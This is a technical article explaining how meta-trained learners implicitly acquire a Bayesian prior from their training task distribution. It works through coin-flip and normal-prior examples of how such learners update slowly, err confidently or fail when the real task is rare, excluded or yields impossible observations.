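# Meta-learned priors that are wrong about the task: slow updating, confident error and the lack of prior revision

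## How meta-training builds a prior into a learner

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, trains a machine learning system on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data. In memory-based meta-learning, a neural network's weights are fixed after a long period of training, and it then adapts only through the contents of its memory or input. For example, an agent trained in a broad class of mazes learns how to explore mazes, including ones it has never entered, whereas training in a single maze teaches it the way through that maze. Large language models show a similar ability, called in-context learning, when they continue a pattern from a few examples in a prompt.

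A meta-trained learner adapts quickly because training has already fixed which tasks it treats as likely. This helps as long as new tasks resemble the old ones. If the real task was rare in training or missing from it, the learner's built-in expectations conflict with the evidence, and they can't be retrained because the weights are frozen. How strongly they affect its predictions can be worked out fairly exactly, at least in the ideal case, because there the learner makes the same predictions as Bayes's rule with a particular prior.

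### The training loop

A task here is a rule or probability distribution that generates the observations of one episode, such as a coin with a certain bias or a maze with a certain layout. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a theoretical report from DeepMind, describes a general recipe for meta-training on such tasks. For prediction, the recipe has four steps, which training repeats until the loss stops falling.

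1. Reset the network's memory to a fixed starting state, so that nothing carries over from the previous episode.
2. Draw a task at random from the training distribution.
3. Generate a sequence of observations from that task. Before each observation the network outputs a probability for every possible outcome.
4. Adjust the weights a little to reduce the log loss on the sequence. The log loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened: 1 bit for a probability of one half, about 3.3 bits for one tenth.

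During meta-training, the network receives only the observations so far, not the identity of the task. This is enough for it to learn to update by Bayes's rule without anyone programming the rule in.

Suppose the training distribution holds just two tasks, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and each is used in half of the episodes. Out of 10,000 episodes, about 3,400 open with two heads, 3,200 from the first coin and 200 from the second. In about 2,600 of those 3,400, the third flip is also heads. The first two flips are the same in all 3,400 episodes, so the network minimizes its log loss by predicting heads with the overall frequency, 2,600/3,400, or 76%. Bayes's rule gives the same number. Ortega and colleagues call such training data "Bayes-filtered" because the sampling procedure has already done the inference, and the network only has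 to fit the resulting frequencies.

### The mixture and the posterior

Write P(τ) for the probability that the loop draws task τ. This is the task prior, the probability that the finished learner in effect gives each task before any data arrive. A whole sequence x then has the probability

M(x) = Σ P(τ) P(x | τ),

where the sum runs over all tasks. M is the mixture over tasks. It looks like a static average, but conditioning it on the observations so far turns it into an adaptive predictor:

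M(next | past) = Σ P(τ | past) P(next | τ, past).

Each task implies its own prediction, which is weighted by the posterior P(τ | past), the probability of that task given the observations. The posterior is proportional to P(τ) P(past | τ), so a task has more weight if it was common in training and makes the observed data likely.

For two tasks A and B, the log odds are often the handiest way to follow the posterior. They are the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and every observation adds one term to them:

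log odds after the data = log [P(A)/P(B)] + Σ log [P(x | A)/P(x | B)].

If the observations within a task depend on one another, each term is conditional on the earlier ones. The prior enters this sum only once, as the starting value, which is zero for the two coins. A head adds log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits in favour of the first coin, and a tail subtracts 2 bits. Two heads give 4 bits, or odds of 16 to 1, which matches the earlier counts of 3,200 and 200 episodes.

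### Why the lowest loss belongs to the Bayesian predictor

The coin count suggests that a network with the lowest possible loss will reproduce M. The general proof is short, and it needs one more quantity. The KL divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)],

the average extra log loss from predicting with Q when P is true. Take a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. A forecaster who says 50% before every flip pays 1 bit per flip. A forecaster who knows the bias pays 0.72 bits on average. The KL divergence is the difference, 0.28 bits per observation.

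Now let Q(x) be the probability that the network gives to a whole sequence, that is, the product of its successive predictions. Drawing a task and then a sequence from it amounts to drawing the sequence from M. The network's expected loss in excess of M's own is therefore

E[−log Q(x)] − E[−log M(x)] = E[log (M(x)/Q(x))] = D(M‖Q).

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that no network can have a lower average loss than M, and that a network with the same average loss must have the same distribution as M. This follows because a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The remaining loss, E[−log M(x)], is the entropy of the training sequences, which training cannot reduce.

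If the network's distribution Q equals M over whole sequences, the network must also match M's next prediction after every history that training can produce. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) write the divergence D(M‖Q) as a sum with one term for each position in the sequence, where each term is the average KL divergence between M's next prediction and the network's. None of the terms can be negative, so if the total is zero, every term is zero. The argument doesn't constrain the network's predictions after histories that have probability zero under M.

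M is thus the Bayes-optimal predictor, the one with the lowest expected loss when tasks come from the task prior. In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), which uses predicting insect lengths as its running example, the predictor is optimal on average over all the species that can be encountered, but not necessarily for any one species. P(τ) reflects only how often the meta-training loop drew the task. If a designer samples a task once in a thousand episodes, its prior probability is one in a thousand, however often it comes up in use.

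Networks meta-trained with losses other than log loss can also learn Bayesian quantities, and the loss determines which one. In *Learning to Infer*, Li and Yang (2026) train networks to estimate parameters and to select statistical models. With squared error, the ideal network outputs the posterior mean of the parameter; with cross-entropy over candidate models, it outputs their posterior probabilities. The task distribution supplies the prior in both cases.

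### Coins of every bias: Laplace's rule

The two-coin prior is artificially narrow. A more natural training distribution draws a fresh coin for each episode with a bias θ spread evenly between 0 and 1. After h heads in n flips, the posterior density of θ is proportional to θʰ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ, and the predicted probability of heads is the mean of θ under that density:

∫ θʰ⁺¹(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ dθ / ∫ θʰ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ dθ = (h + 1)/(n + 2).

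The last step uses the standard integral ∫ θᵃ(1−θ)ᵇ dθ = a! b!/(a + b + 1)!. The result is Laplace's rule, (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), which gives heads a probability of 1/2 before the first flip, 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two. The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the real flips.

Other priors correspond to different numbers of imaginary flips. With a Beta(a, b) prior, the predicted probability of heads is a/(a + b), and each observed head adds 1 to a while each tail adds 1 to b. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Under Beta(1, 5), where most coins favour tails, the first prediction is 1/6, and two heads in a row raise it only to 3/8. After two heads, a learner meta-trained on Beta(1, 5) coins would therefore give heads a 38% chance on the third flip, while a learner meta-trained on uniform coins would give it 75%. Both would be optimal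 for the coins they trained on.

A network can learn to count without being told to. Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory state from step to step, with 20 cells on sequences of ten coin flips. The exact rule for predicting the next flip needs only the number of heads and the number of tails, so its states form a lattice in which heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same point. When they projected the LSTM's memory onto two dimensions, its states formed a very similar lattice.

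### Two conditions

The derivation identifies the predictor with the lowest loss. A real network will learn that predictor only if it can represent it and training converges to it.

The first condition can fail simply because the network lacks memory. For the coins, a network that receives only the last three flips cannot compute Laplace's rule however long it trains. The second condition is harder to check from the outside, since a low average loss can coexist with large errors on rare tasks. Li and Teng prove that if training stops with an excess loss of η bits per sequence, the extra error on a task with prior probability w can be of the order of η/w, and that this bound is tight up to a constant. For a task that made up a thousandth of training, an excess loss of a hundredth of a bit allows an extra error of around ten bits. This is a worst case, and the extra error averaged over the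 training distribution stays of order η. The ideal account is therefore least reliable on improbable tasks, where trained networks do not always follow it.

### The founding test

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory empirically on 14 kinds of problem whose exact Bayesian solution can be computed. Ten were prediction problems: coins under three different Beta priors, three-sided dice under three priors, and two cases each of exponential and Gaussian observations. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs and must balance trying them out against using the better one. Every episode lasted 20 steps. For each problem, the team trained ten LSTM networks from different random starting weights.

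On the prediction problems, the team gave the LSTMs and the exact solutions the same observations and added up the KL divergence between their predictions over the episode. On the bandits, they compared rewards, because several strategies can be equally good. After training, the LSTMs were virtually indistinguishable from the exact solutions, and the separate training runs all converged on the same behaviour.

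An LSTM could match the exact solution's outputs while computing them differently, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared memory states. They trained a small auxiliary network to translate LSTM states into states of the exact solution. From the translated states, the exact solution produced almost the same outputs as the LSTM. Translation in the other direction worked less well, probably because the LSTM keeps unnecessary distinctions. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to one state in the exact solution but may lead to two in the LSTM, and a function can't map one state to two. On the bandits, even untrained LSTMs had states that were easy to translate, probably because a large random network stores its whole input history. The match in outputs after translation is therefore better evidence than the match in states.

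The test episodes in this experiment came from the same distribution as the training episodes, so the prior was correct by design, and the results don't show what happens when a prior is wrong. The team also ran some networks without recurrent memory, which saw only a window of recent observations, and these did much worse when the window was short. The team left open what kind of suboptimal solution meta-training produces in more complex settings, where the network may be incapable of the optimal solution or training may stop before reaching it.

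### A prior that nobody wrote down

In this theory, saying that a learner "has" a prior means that, after any history that training could produce, the network makes the same predictions as M. The prior is a compact description of that behaviour. The weights need not contain a table that lists a probability for each task.

Describing a learner as having a prior is meaningful because predictions can determine a prior. A predictor is exchangeable if the probability it gives to a sequence does not depend on the order of the observations. By de Finetti's theorem, any predictor that is exchangeable at every length assigns probabilities exactly as if a hidden distribution were drawn from a prior and the observations were then drawn independently from that distribution. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) applies this to neural sequence models, where next-step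 probabilities are enough to define a complete Bayesian model. Statisticians have long started from predictions in this way, and *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) calls the approach "Bayesian learning without the prior".

One can even estimate a trained network's prior from the sequences it generates. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, trained a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) on coins whose biases were drawn uniformly. They had it generate many long sequences from an empty prompt and recorded the share of ones in each. These shares are samples from the prior that the network in effect uses, and their distribution was close to uniform. When the prompt contained 5 ones and 27 zeros, the shares closely followed the exact posterior, Beta(6, 28). A single prediction would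 have revealed much less, because the uniform prior and the two-coin prior both give a first prediction of one half and differ only in later predictions. The recovered prior is approximate, since a trained network is only roughly exchangeable.

Meta-training can build a quite specific prior into a learner. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) trained transformers to solve regression problems from prompts, half of which opened with a description of the likely solution. For some networks, the description was relevant in only 90% of the training prompts that had one. Before any examples appear, the optimal response is to multiply the description's prediction by its reliability, 0.9, and these networks multiplied it by about 0.88. They kept doing this in tests where every description was relevant and the right factor was 1, because a description alone doesn't show how reliable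 the test descriptions are.

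## Four ways a task can fall outside what the prior expects

The prior in that last experiment was only mildly wrong, but a real task can differ much more from the training distribution. How Bayes's rule then behaves depends on how much probability the prior gives to the true task and to tasks near it. There are four cases, which coins can illustrate.

1. The true task is improbable. In training, 999 episodes out of 1,000 use a fair coin and one uses a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The coin in use is the 90% coin.
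2. The true task has probability zero, but the prior gives probability to tasks arbitrarily close to it. Training coins have biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the coin in use lands heads exactly 70% of the time.
3. The true task is separate from every task in the support. Training coins land heads either less than a third of the time or more than two thirds of the time, and the coin in use is fair.
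4. The observations were impossible under every training task. Training coins landed only heads or tails, and the coin in use comes to rest on its edge.

For the improbable 90% coin, the log odds start about 10 bits against the true task. Each head adds 0.85 bits in its favour and each tail subtracts 2.3 bits. Since heads are nine times as common, the log odds rise on average, and the learner eventually identifies the right coin, though the low starting point delays it.

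### Why an exact bias of 70% does no harm

A prior probability of zero does not always prevent learning. If a network is trained on coins whose biases are spread evenly, every exact bias has prior probability zero, including those of the training coins. Yet Laplace's rule, which follows from this prior, predicts heads with probability 69.6% after 70 heads in 100 flips, and 69.96% after 700 in 1,000.

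It succeeds because coins with almost the same bias make almost the same predictions, and together these coins have substantial prior probability. A short calculation makes this precise. Let P* be the true task, and let N be the set of tasks τ for which the KL divergence D(P*‖P(· | τ)) is less than a small number δ per observation. The mixture M contains all the tasks in N, so for every sequence x

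M(x) ≥ P(N) × [average of P(x | τ) over the tasks in N].

Now take logarithms and average over n independent observations from the true task. The KL divergence from P* to an average of several distributions is never more than the average of the separate divergences, so

expected extra log loss of M compared with P* ≤ log [1/P(N)] + nδ.

For the 70% coin, every bias between 65% and 75% has a divergence below 0.01 bits, and the uniform prior gives these biases a total probability of 0.1. The learner's extra loss, compared with a forecaster who knows the bias, is therefore at most a fixed 3.3 bits plus 0.01 bits per flip. Over 1,000 flips, this bound is 13.3 bits, and the average extra loss is about 4 bits.

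The true task is in the prior's support in the KL sense if N has positive prior probability for every δ > 0. The one-off loss log [1/P(N)] is then finite for each δ, so its share per observation tends to zero as data accumulate. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the total extra loss per observation also tends to zero.

Closeness in bias would be a less reliable test. Suppose training used only two coins, one that always lands heads and one that lands heads 90% of the time, and the real coin lands heads 99.9% of the time. The always-heads coin differs from the real one by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the first tail permanently rules it out. Its KL divergence from the truth is infinite. The 90% coin has a divergence of only 0.14 bits, so it is the closer task for prediction.

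### What the theorems say about unfamiliar tasks

The bound concerns predictions. Whether the posterior converges to the true task is a separate question, which statisticians call consistency. The oldest general answer is Joseph Doob's theorem of 1949, which implies that the posterior converges to the true task for all tasks except a set with prior probability zero (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986, *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*). This is reassuring while the training loop supplies the tasks, but a user may bring a task from the exceptional set, which the theorem doesn't cover.

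*On Bayes Procedures* (Schwartz, 1965) gives conditions that apply to individual tasks. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) states them in a modern form, with two conditions for independent observations. Some statistical test must be able to tell the true task from tasks outside its neighbourhood, and the true task must be in the prior's KL support. If both hold, the posterior probability of the neighbourhood tends to 1. Diaconis and Freedman's criterion for coins is simpler. The posterior finds a bias exactly when the prior gives positive probability to every open interval around it.

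The KL condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Kleijn's counterexample, observations fall in an interval of width 1 whose location is unknown. Any shift of the interval makes some of the true observations impossible, so the KL divergence between two different locations is infinite. No prior therefore meets the condition, but the posterior still converges to the true location.

The condition is also sensitive to small changes in the prior. If a designer removes all coins with biases between 69% and 71% from the uniform training distribution, only 2% of episodes change, but a 70% coin moves from the second case to the third. *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2014) proves more generally that moving an arbitrarily small share of the prior's probability can change the learner's long-run posterior.

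In practice, the size of the gap matters more than its existence. The prior still includes the 69% coin, and predicting with it instead of the 70% coin adds only about one bit of loss every 3,000 flips. Any real training run leaves small gaps like this because it draws finitely many coins. After a million draws, the nearest training coin typically differs from the real one by about a millionth, which is too little for any user to notice.

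### A wrong prior and a wrong model are the same fault

The prior has zero density between one third and two thirds, so the posterior density there stays zero whatever the flips are. Genewein and colleagues point out that if heads and tails are exactly equal in number, the posterior keeps this gap and has a peak on each side. For a fair coin, predicting with the nearest available biases, one third or two thirds, gives an expected log loss 0.085 bits per flip higher than predicting with the true bias, and more data do not remove this excess. The posterior usually concentrates near the closest task the prior allows, although Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2015), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show that this requires stronger assumptions than the KL condition.

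If a learner is meta-trained on coins of every bias and then given a sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails, none of its training coins can explain the pattern, because their flips were independent. The fair coin fits best, but it still has a loss of 1 bit per flip on a sequence that someone who knows the rule can predict perfectly.

A statistician would usually say that in the gap example the model of independent flips is right but the prior over biases is wrong, while in the alternating example the model itself is wrong. This distinction disappears for a meta-trained learner, because each task is a complete distribution over sequences, and the training loop can be thought of as assigning a probability to every such distribution. It assigns zero to the fair coin in the first example and to the alternating rule in the second, so in both cases M is a sum that lacks the term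 for the true task. Assuming that flips are independent amounts to a prior that gives probability zero to every form of dependence.

The statistician's distinction still helps in deciding what to repair, but it doesn't settle whether more data will help. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, write that only a change of model can fix a wrong model, whereas enough data can overcome a bad prior. The second claim holds if the prior gives some probability to the neighbourhood of the truth. In the gap case the prior gives none, so the data can't overcome it even though the model is correct.

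Genewein and colleagues use a similar criterion. They call a task "substantially" novel if it requires behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the training mixture, and they exclude a coin bias that never came up during training under a uniform prior. They add that novelty is hard to judge for the largest language models, whose training distribution is known only implicitly.

### Impossible observations

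In the first three cases, Bayes's rule still determines what the learner should predict. The rule fails when a coin lands on its edge and every training task gave that outcome probability zero. Every task's likelihood is then zero, so the posterior, which is prior times likelihood divided by the sum of these products over all tasks, is 0/0. M's next prediction is also undefined, because it is the ratio of two sequence probabilities that are both zero.

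Taking limits doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the two coins that land heads 80% and 20% of the time can each also land on their edge with a tiny probability. If that probability is the same for both coins, an edge leaves the posterior unchanged. If it is four times as high for the 80% coin, an edge provides 2 bits of evidence for that coin, the same as a head. As the probabilities shrink towards zero, the training data become identical under the two assumptions, but the correct responses to an edge remain different.

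The training loss doesn't distinguish between them either, because it doesn't constrain predictions after histories of probability zero. Two networks can therefore both be perfect on the training distribution and disagree completely after an edge.

A network still produces an output, because it applies its weights to any input. Suppose it has one input unit for heads, one for tails and one for the edge. The edge unit is zero throughout training, so the weights attached to it receive no gradient. Unless some other rule shrinks them, they keep their random starting values, which partly determine how the network's memory changes the first time the coin lands on its edge. The network's next prediction is an extrapolation that doesn't correspond to any posterior.

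Genewein and colleagues found evidence that such inputs can change a network's predictions in ways that ordinary observations can't. They trained networks on coins of every bias, then searched for short prefixes that would prepare them to predict a 20% coin. Prefixes of six vectors that could take any numerical values, and so matched no sequence of heads and tails, led to optimal predictions, while even the best six real flips did not. Because the team tuned these vectors carefully, the experiment doesn't show how a network responds to a strange symbol that appears by accident.

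A familiar symbol can also be impossible in context. If half the training coins always land heads and the other half always land tails, a head followed by a tail has probability zero. A fair coin could easily produce those flips, but the prior gives fair coins no probability. Evans and Moshonov prove more generally that if only parameter values with no prior probability could produce the data, the data are impossible under the mixture.

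A coin that occasionally lands on its edge is an excluded task from the first flip, and its KL divergence from every training coin is infinite. But until it first lands on its edge, Bayes's rule still works and the data don't reveal the problem.

### Prior-data conflict and ordinary surprise

Evans and Moshonov say prior-data conflict occurs when the prior puts most of its probability on distributions that make the data surprising, and little or none on the distributions in the model that would make the data unsurprising. To check for conflict in coin flips, they compare the number of heads with its distribution under M. They add up the probabilities of all counts that are no more probable than the observed one, and a small total indicates conflict. They ignore the order of the flips because, once the count is fixed, the order has the same distribution under every prior over biases.

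The example uses a Beta(5, 20) prior, under which the average coin lands heads 20% of the time. Ten flips of a 90% coin gave 9 heads and a total of 0.000117, while ten flips of a 25% coin gave 1 head and a total of 0.74. After the 9 heads and 1 tail, the prior updates to Beta(14, 21), so a learner would still give heads only a 40% chance on the next flip. Under a uniform prior every count is equally probable, so the total is always 1 and the check can't detect a conflict.

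A likely task can produce unlikely data, so an improbable observation is not enough to show a conflict with the prior. In the two-coin setting, the first three flips of the 80% coin are all tails in 0.8% of its episodes. The posterior then favours the wrong coin by 64 to 1, even though the prior is exactly right. Later flips correct the mistake. The probability of an exact sequence is an even worse guide, because every sequence of 100 fair flips has a probability below 10⁻³⁰ and one of them has to occur.

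Sometimes the data are surprising under every task in the prior's support. Five heads in ten flips has a probability of 2.6% under either training coin. This result could be chance, or the coin could be fair and missing from the prior. Evans and Moshonov note that more data can distinguish between these explanations. Under either training coin, 50 heads in 100 flips has a probability of about 1 in 60 billion.

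Genuine conflict remains detectable as data accumulate. Evans and Moshonov show this for normally distributed measurements with an unknown mean and a normal prior on that mean. As the sample grows, their measure of conflict approaches the prior probability of a mean at least as far from the prior's centre as the true one. If the true mean is three prior standard deviations from the centre, this probability is 0.27%, so the conflict is still detectable even when there is enough data that the prior no longer distorts the estimate.

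The measure also depends on the plan for when to stop collecting data. With a uniform prior, if the plan is to flip a coin 100 times and one flip lands heads, the value is 1. If the plan is to flip until the first head, and it comes on flip 100, the value is 0.01. The posterior is the same in both cases, so a learner's posterior alone isn't enough to determine whether there is a conflict under this measure.

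### Cromwell's rule

The usual advice for avoiding a prior that excludes the truth is Cromwell's rule, which reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and logical truths. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 urged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Following the rule in meta-training means giving every task that might matter some share of the episodes.

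The rule cannot be followed literally for coins of every bias, because at most countably many biases can have positive probability. It is also stricter than necessary, as we saw with the 70% coin. A workable version requires positive probability in every neighbourhood of every possible task. Freedman (1963) proves in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* that this is enough when observations are independent and have finitely many possible values.

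When there are infinitely many possible values, the posterior can converge to the wrong distribution even if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true one. Neighbourhoods here are defined by comparing the probabilities of individual values. Freedman constructed such a prior for what amounts to a die with faces 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. The true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4, but the posterior converges to a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

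Kleijn describes a related construction by Freedman that makes the mechanism easier to see. Half of the prior probability goes to a single wrong distribution that allows every face, and the other half to distributions that each rule out some face. One of these can be very close to the truth if the face it rules out is rare. But every face eventually turns up, and each new one eliminates the distributions that ruled it out. For a suitable choice of prior, only the wrong distribution remains. The eliminated distributions all have an infinite KL divergence from the truth, which is why they don't count as near it under Schwartz's condition.

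Hedging a prior by adding more possibilities can make it worse. Freedman and Diaconis (1983) show in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* that mixing a prior that always finds the truth with a point mass on one additional distribution can produce a prior that sometimes fails to find it.

Cromwell's rule also doesn't guarantee fast updating, and it can't protect against a task that no designer thought to include. Even a task that was included may never be sampled during training. If its probability is one in a million, a run of 100,000 episodes will miss it about nine times out of ten.

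## Slow updating when the true task is improbable

If the true task appeared in training but only rarely, a learner that follows Bayes's rule eventually identifies it. How long this takes depends on how rare the task was and how quickly the observations distinguish it from the tasks that were common in training.

### How long the learner takes

Suppose 999 training episodes out of 1,000 used a fair coin, one used a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and the coin in use is the 80% coin. Natural logarithms are more convenient here than base 2, so the unit becomes the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The log odds in favour of the 80% coin start at ln(1/999), or −6.91 nats. Each head adds ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 nats and each tail subtracts ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.916 nats. Because the real coin lands heads 80% of the time, the average gain per flip is

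0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193 nats.

This is the KL divergence from the 80% coin to the fair coin. For any two tasks with independent observations, the log odds in favour of the true one rise on average by D(true‖rival) per observation. Their expected value therefore reaches zero after

n = log(prior odds against the true task) / D(true‖rival)

observations. For the 80% coin this is 6.91/0.193, or about 36 flips. If only one training episode in a million had used that coin, it would be 13.8/0.193, or about 72. Only the logarithm of the prior odds matters, so making the task a thousand times rarer adds just another 36 flips.

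How much the true coin differs from a fair one makes a larger difference:

| True chance of heads | Average gain per flip | Flips to even odds, prior 1 in 1,000 | Flips to even odds, prior 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.020 nats | 343 | 686 |
| 80% | 0.193 nats | 36 | 72 |
| 90% | 0.368 nats | 19 | 38 |

The learner's predictions hardly change until the log odds approach zero. After 20 flips with 16 heads, the 80% coin has a posterior probability of 4.5%, and the learner gives heads a 51.4% chance on the next flip. A learner meta-trained on coins of every bias would give 77%. At even odds the prediction is 65%, and after 50 flips with 40 heads it is 78%. With a prior of one in a million, the prediction after those 50 flips would be only 50.5%. The posterior probability takes about 31 flips to climb from 5% to 95% whatever the prior, so a lower prior delays the change but doesn't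 make it more gradual.

These figures are averages, and individual runs vary widely. After 36 flips, the log odds have a standard deviation of 3.3 nats, equal to the average progress made in 17 flips. By then, 57% of runs have reached even odds.

A learner can use only as many observations as fit in its context. The average gain from T observations is enough to overcome prior odds of exp(T × D) to 1 against the true task. For the 80% coin, this is 47 to 1 in the 20-step episodes that Mikulik and colleagues used, and about 228,000 to 1 in a context of 64 flips. Doubling the length squares these odds. A prior of 1 in 1,000 is too low for the 20-step episode but not for the longer context, and a prior of 1 in a million is too low for both.

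After 20 flips, the learner predicts 51.4%, close to the 50% it would predict if its prior excluded the 80% coin, so an observer who stopped there could easily conclude that it cannot represent that coin. A language model can hold thousands of examples in its context, so context length need not limit its updating.

### A bound on the total loss

A Bayesian can reply that the delay is cheap. The argument is the one used for the 70% coin, with the true task τ* itself in place of its neighbourhood. M(x) is at least P(τ*) P(x | τ*) for every sequence x, so

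−log M(x) ≤ −log P(x | τ*) + log [1/P(τ*)].

The left side is the learner's total log loss, and the first term on the right is the loss of a forecaster who knew the task from the start. The difference is at most log(1/prior), which is 6.9 nats for a prior of 1 in 1,000 and 13.8 nats for one in a million. This bound does not grow with the number of observations, because the prior gives positive probability to the true task itself. It holds for every sequence, not only on average.

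The bound also explains why a longer wait need not mean a greater total loss. A 60% coin takes ten times as long to identify as an 80% coin, but predicting 50% for a 60% coin adds only a tenth as much loss per flip. The total loss, which is the number of flips multiplied by the loss per flip, is about log(1/prior) in both cases.

By Bayes's rule, the excess loss so far is exactly log [P(τ* | x)/P(τ*)], the logarithm of the ratio of the true task's posterior probability to its prior probability. When the true task's posterior probability reaches 1/2, a learner that started at 1 in 1,000 has incurred an excess loss of ln 500, or 6.2 nats, which is 90% of its eventual total.

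*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for the average task. When tasks come from the prior, the expected excess loss over a whole sequence equals the mutual information between the task and the observations. This cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, which is the average of log(1/prior) over tasks. For a mixture of N models and a sequence of T observations, the excess is at most log(N)/T per observation. With 1,000 models and 64 observations, that is 0.11 nats. Jeon and colleagues suggest that a few examples in a prompt can be enough because they only have to identify one of many models already learned in training.

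However, the average can hide a large excess loss on improbable tasks. The prior with 999 fair episodes in 1,000 has an entropy of 0.008 nats, so the average excess loss is tiny. The excess loss for a user with the 80% coin can be almost 900 times as large.

### When a bounded total is little comfort

The bound limits the total excess loss, but nearly all of that loss can come at the start. A forecaster who ignored the data and always gave heads 50% would have an expected excess loss of 3.9 nats over 20 flips of the 80% coin. This is below the bound of 6.9 nats, so a forecaster can satisfy the bound without learning anything from a context of that length.

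It also helps little when early errors are harmful. A doctor who relies on a forecast to choose a patient's first dose gains nothing if the forecast becomes accurate by the fortieth dose. Log loss counts errors equally wherever they occur in the sequence, but most of the harm may come from the first few predictions.

The bound also applies to each episode separately, because clearing the learner's memory returns the log odds to −6.91 nats. If someone uses the 80% coin in a hundred long episodes and clears the memory each time, the total excess loss will be close to 690 nats.

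### A normal prior and a distant mean

The delay can be worse with a continuous prior, because the prior density can be extremely low for tasks that are only moderately far from the training tasks. Suppose each task is a number θ, training draws θ from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each observation is θ plus normal noise of variance 1. After n observations with average x̄, the posterior is

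N(n x̄/(n + 1), 1/(n + 1)).

The prior has the same weight as one imaginary observation of 0. Suppose the real observations average 10, and the first one is 10. The posterior is then N(5, 0.5), which matches neither the prior nor the observation well, because its mean is five prior standard deviations from the prior mean and five noise standard deviations from the observation. It is also narrow, so 10 is about seven posterior standard deviations from its mean.

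The compromise follows from the shape of the normal density, whose logarithm falls with the square of the distance from the mean. If θ is 10 and the noise is 0, the joint log density is 50 nats below its peak. If θ and the noise are both 5, it is 12.5 + 12.5 = 25 nats below. Two deviations of 5 are much more probable than one of 10, so the posterior is centered halfway between the prior mean and the observation.

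The posterior variance depends only on the number of observations. A first observation of 0.1 would have produced an equally narrow posterior, so the learner's stated uncertainty doesn't reflect how badly the data conflict with the prior.

More data do correct the error. The distance between 10 and the posterior mean is 10/(n + 1), and the posterior standard deviation is 1/√(n + 1), so 10 is 10/√(n + 1) standard deviations from the posterior mean. It comes within two standard deviations only at n = 24. An average of 20 would take 99 observations, because the number needed grows with the square of the average's distance from the prior mean.

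If θ really is 10, the expected excess log loss over 24 observations is 49 nats, 25 of them from the first observation. The total has no upper limit here, because any exact value of θ has probability zero under the prior, but after the first few dozen observations it grows only about as fast as half the logarithm of the number of observations.

### Heavier tails

A Student-t distribution is bell-shaped like the normal but has heavier tails. With ν degrees of freedom, its density falls as 1/|θ|^(ν+1) for large |θ|, so a lower ν makes the tails heavier. If training had drawn θ from a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1, a single observation of 10 would give a posterior mean of about 9.6 and a posterior standard deviation of about 1. With this prior, an unusual task is a much more probable explanation of the observation than extreme noise.

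The heavy-tailed prior also pulls the estimate towards zero less strongly as the observation becomes more extreme, while the normal prior's pull grows in proportion to the observation. The weaker pull helps if the noise has variance 1. But if the reading of 10 came from a faulty sensor, the learner with the heavy-tailed prior would move its estimate almost all the way to 10, and the normal prior would limit the error.

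Heavier tails also leave less probability for other values. Compared with N(0, 1), the scaled Student-t has more density close to zero and beyond about 2.8, but less in between, so a learner with this prior is at a disadvantage on slightly unusual tasks.

Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove a general theorem about the effect of the tails. Let π(θ*) be the prior density at the true task and T the number of observations. For any number ρ between 0 and 1,

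expected divergence ≤ [(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] × log [1/π(θ*)]/T + O(log T/T).

The left side measures how far the posterior is from the true task. It is the per-observation Rényi divergence of order ρ between a task drawn from the posterior and the true task, averaged over the posterior and the data. The Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence as ρ tends to 1. The remainder O(log T/T) either doesn't depend on the prior or is negligible next to the first term. The theorem assumes an ideal Bayesian predictor but allows the observations within a task to depend on one another. It describes the posterior after all T observations, not an average over the context.

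For a one-dimensional task far from the centre of the prior, the first term grows as follows:

- Under a Student-t prior, it grows as (ν + 1) log|θ*|/T.
- Under a generalised normal prior, whose density is proportional to exp(−|θ/α|^β), it grows as |θ*|^β/T. The ordinary normal distribution has β = 2, and a lower β means heavier tails.

The difference is already large at θ* = 10. The following values are for priors with mean 0 and variance 1:

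| Prior | log(1/density) at θ = 10, in nats |
|---|---|
| Generalised normal, β = 2.5 | 106.0 |
| Normal | 50.9 |
| Generalised normal, β = 1.5 | 25.9 |
| Student-t, ν = 10 | 15.1 |
| Generalised normal, β = 1 | 14.5 |
| Student-t, ν = 5 | 11.3 |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 9.7 |

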